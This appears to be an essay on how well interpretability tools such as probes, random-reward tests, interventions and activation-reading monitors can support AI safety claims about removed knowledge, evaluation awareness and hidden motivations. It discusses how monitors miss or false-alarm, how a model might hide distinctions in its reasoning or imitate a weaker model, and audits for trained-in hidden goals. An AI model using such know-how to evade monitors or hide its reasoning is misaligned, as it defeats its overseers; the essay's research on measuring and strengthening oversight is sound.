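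Random rewards help separate what a model already had from what training taught it. The rewards cannot have supplied the answers, so a large gain suggests that the ability was already latent. The gain still depends on the inputs. When Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, one checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never got above 23%.

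They describe three stages in the development of OLMo-2. At first, even rewarding correct answers barely helps. Later, rewarding correct answers works, but random rewards still do little. In the last stage, random rewards can also produce large gains. A model whose dangerous knowledge is gone should respond to rewards as OLMo-2 does in the first stage. But I'm not sure how far the method carries over from arithmetic to facts. Random rewards can only reinforce something the model sometimes produces, so they may fail to bring back a fact that better training data would recover.

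A sensible test of removal would compare the treated model with a similar one that never saw the dangerous material:

Reach_B(treated model) ≤ Reach_B(model that never saw it) + a small margin

Reachability is a supremum, so each attack an experimenter tries gives only a lower bound on it, just as each probe gives only a lower bound on information. An experimenter can report that certain attacks failed within a given budget, but this doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Excess description length is a useful companion measure because it should be far lower for recovering old knowledge than for learning it from scratch.

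### "Our monitor would have seen it"

This claim requires much less of the network because it is about detecting the concept rather than showing that it is absent. The model may have other encodings of the concept that a cleverer probe might find, but they don't matter if this monitor reacts whenever the concept is present in the cases the developer cares about.

A trained probe's loss gives a lower bound on usable information, so ordinary probing is well suited to showing that a monitor can read a concept, but it can't show that the concept is missing.

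*What are They Thinking?* shows how small such a monitor can be. Its linear probes kept good accuracy with fewer than 80 parameters, in models whose activation vectors have thousands of dimensions. The paper also tested whether the probes could track a concept through a longer text, using 32-sentence stories in which the concept appears only in the two sentences that link the paragraphs. In an excerpt about ambition, the probe's output rose above 0.5 when new words implied ambition and fell again afterwards. The paper takes an output below 0.5 to indicate that the concept is absent, but in a monitor it would be safer to treat such an output only as the lack of an alarm.

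False alarms matter as much as misses. The probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained caught 94% of lies about a hidden goal, with 3% false alarms. If a monitor that good read a million conversations, 100 of which contained such a lie, it would raise 94 correct alarms and about 30,000 false ones. Someone would have to check about 320 alarms for each real one. The developer would probably raise the threshold to reduce the false alarms, and the monitor would then catch fewer of the lies. A safety claim should therefore report the sensitivity at the threshold actually in use.

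Compute also limits which monitors a developer can run. According to Anthropic, a natural language autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. At 300 tokens per activation, reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 3 million tokens of explanation. A linear probe needs one weighted sum per token.

### Narrow readers and rich readers

Anyone who wants to show absence, and not merely detection, faces a dilemma over which family of probes to use.

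The developer can check the claim if it covers only a narrow family of probes. With enough conversations and a limit on the size of the probes' weights, the developer can show that linear probes extract almost nothing about testing from layer 20. But the model's later layers may still extract what those probes miss.

If the probe family is as rich as the model, the claim would cover the model, but the developer could almost never show that no probe in the family finds the concept. The statistical bounds are useless for a family that flexible, and training may miss the best probe. If the probes can recover the prompt or run the model, the claim also becomes false for uninteresting reasons. Cryptographic results also show that networks can have hidden behaviour that no efficient inspector can find.

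Even a fixed family of probes can contain better ones than anyone has found so far. The Jacobian lens, which Donnelly and colleagues tried on their model that secretly marked tests, is a linear map at each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) presented an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. The original averages over many token positions, some of which contribute mostly noise. The new version groups the activations into clusters, fits a map to each, and learns to discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The result is still one linear map per layer, but it more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. A null result from the old lens would be worth rechecking with the new one.

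One way to address the dilemma is to narrow the claim. "No linear probe we trained on these 10,000 conversations did better than 52% on new ones" is true, checkable and useful to other researchers, but a regulator can learn very little from it about whether the model will behave differently in a test.

Interventions are another way to avoid this problem. They test an edit's effect through the model's own later layers, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess how those layers decode the concept. But the experimenter does have to choose which encoding to change. Sutter and colleagues showed that when this choice is too unconstrained, even a random network appears to run any algorithm. If it is too constrained, the edit may leave another copy of the concept in place. I still think interventions provide the best available evidence about whether a model uses a concept, as long as the same kind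 of edit has been shown to work on a concept that the model certainly uses.

The developer can also add evidence from behaviour, which can show that a model draws a distinction but can't by itself show that it doesn't. Mahran proves that a model which draws every distinction a weaker one does could in principle imitate the weaker one exactly, in which case no behavioural test would tell them apart. A safety case that relies on behaviour alone to show absence therefore has to assume that the model isn't imitating a weaker one.

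An evaluator can narrow this gap by reading other channels. Suppose a model controls its written reasoning, but the evaluator can also read a probe and a system log, neither of which the model can influence. Mahran shows that if the evaluator checks the channels against each other, the model can use its reasoning to hide only distinctions that both the probe and the log miss. So even a weak probe is worth adding if it detects a distinction that the log misses. This result depends on the model having no influence over its activations, an assumption that training could undermine.

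### How laboratories use these tools

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both moved their interpretability work towards practical uses of this kind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve directly, and that it would measure progress by experiment. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its first example of influential work.

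A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may soon reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore wants better monitors that read activations. Anthropic already runs some in production that build on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

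In one exercise, auditors had to find a hidden motivation that Anthropic had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Without access to the training data, auditors using natural language autoencoders succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors using other tools. Even at the higher rate, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden motivation. If the probability of a hidden motivation was 0.5 before the audit, and auditors with a 15% success rate never raise a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that probability only to 0.46.

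Anthropic also warns that the explanations sometimes contain invented details, such as phrases that never occurred in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than specific claims, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. They could establish both patterns only for claims about the input, which can be checked against the text, not for claims about the model's internal state. Anthropic therefore looks for themes and tries to confirm them by independent methods.

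Anthropic's safety arguments have nevertheless relied partly on low measured awareness. According to the notes on Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic considered the 29% rate low enough, together with other evidence, to claim "a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's edge-case behavior". The same card reports that Anthropic also inhibited the internal representations of evaluation awareness in an experiment, which is the kind of test a claim about use requires.

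Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) puts its claims in terms of probability. It argues that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Its listed limitations include the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes.
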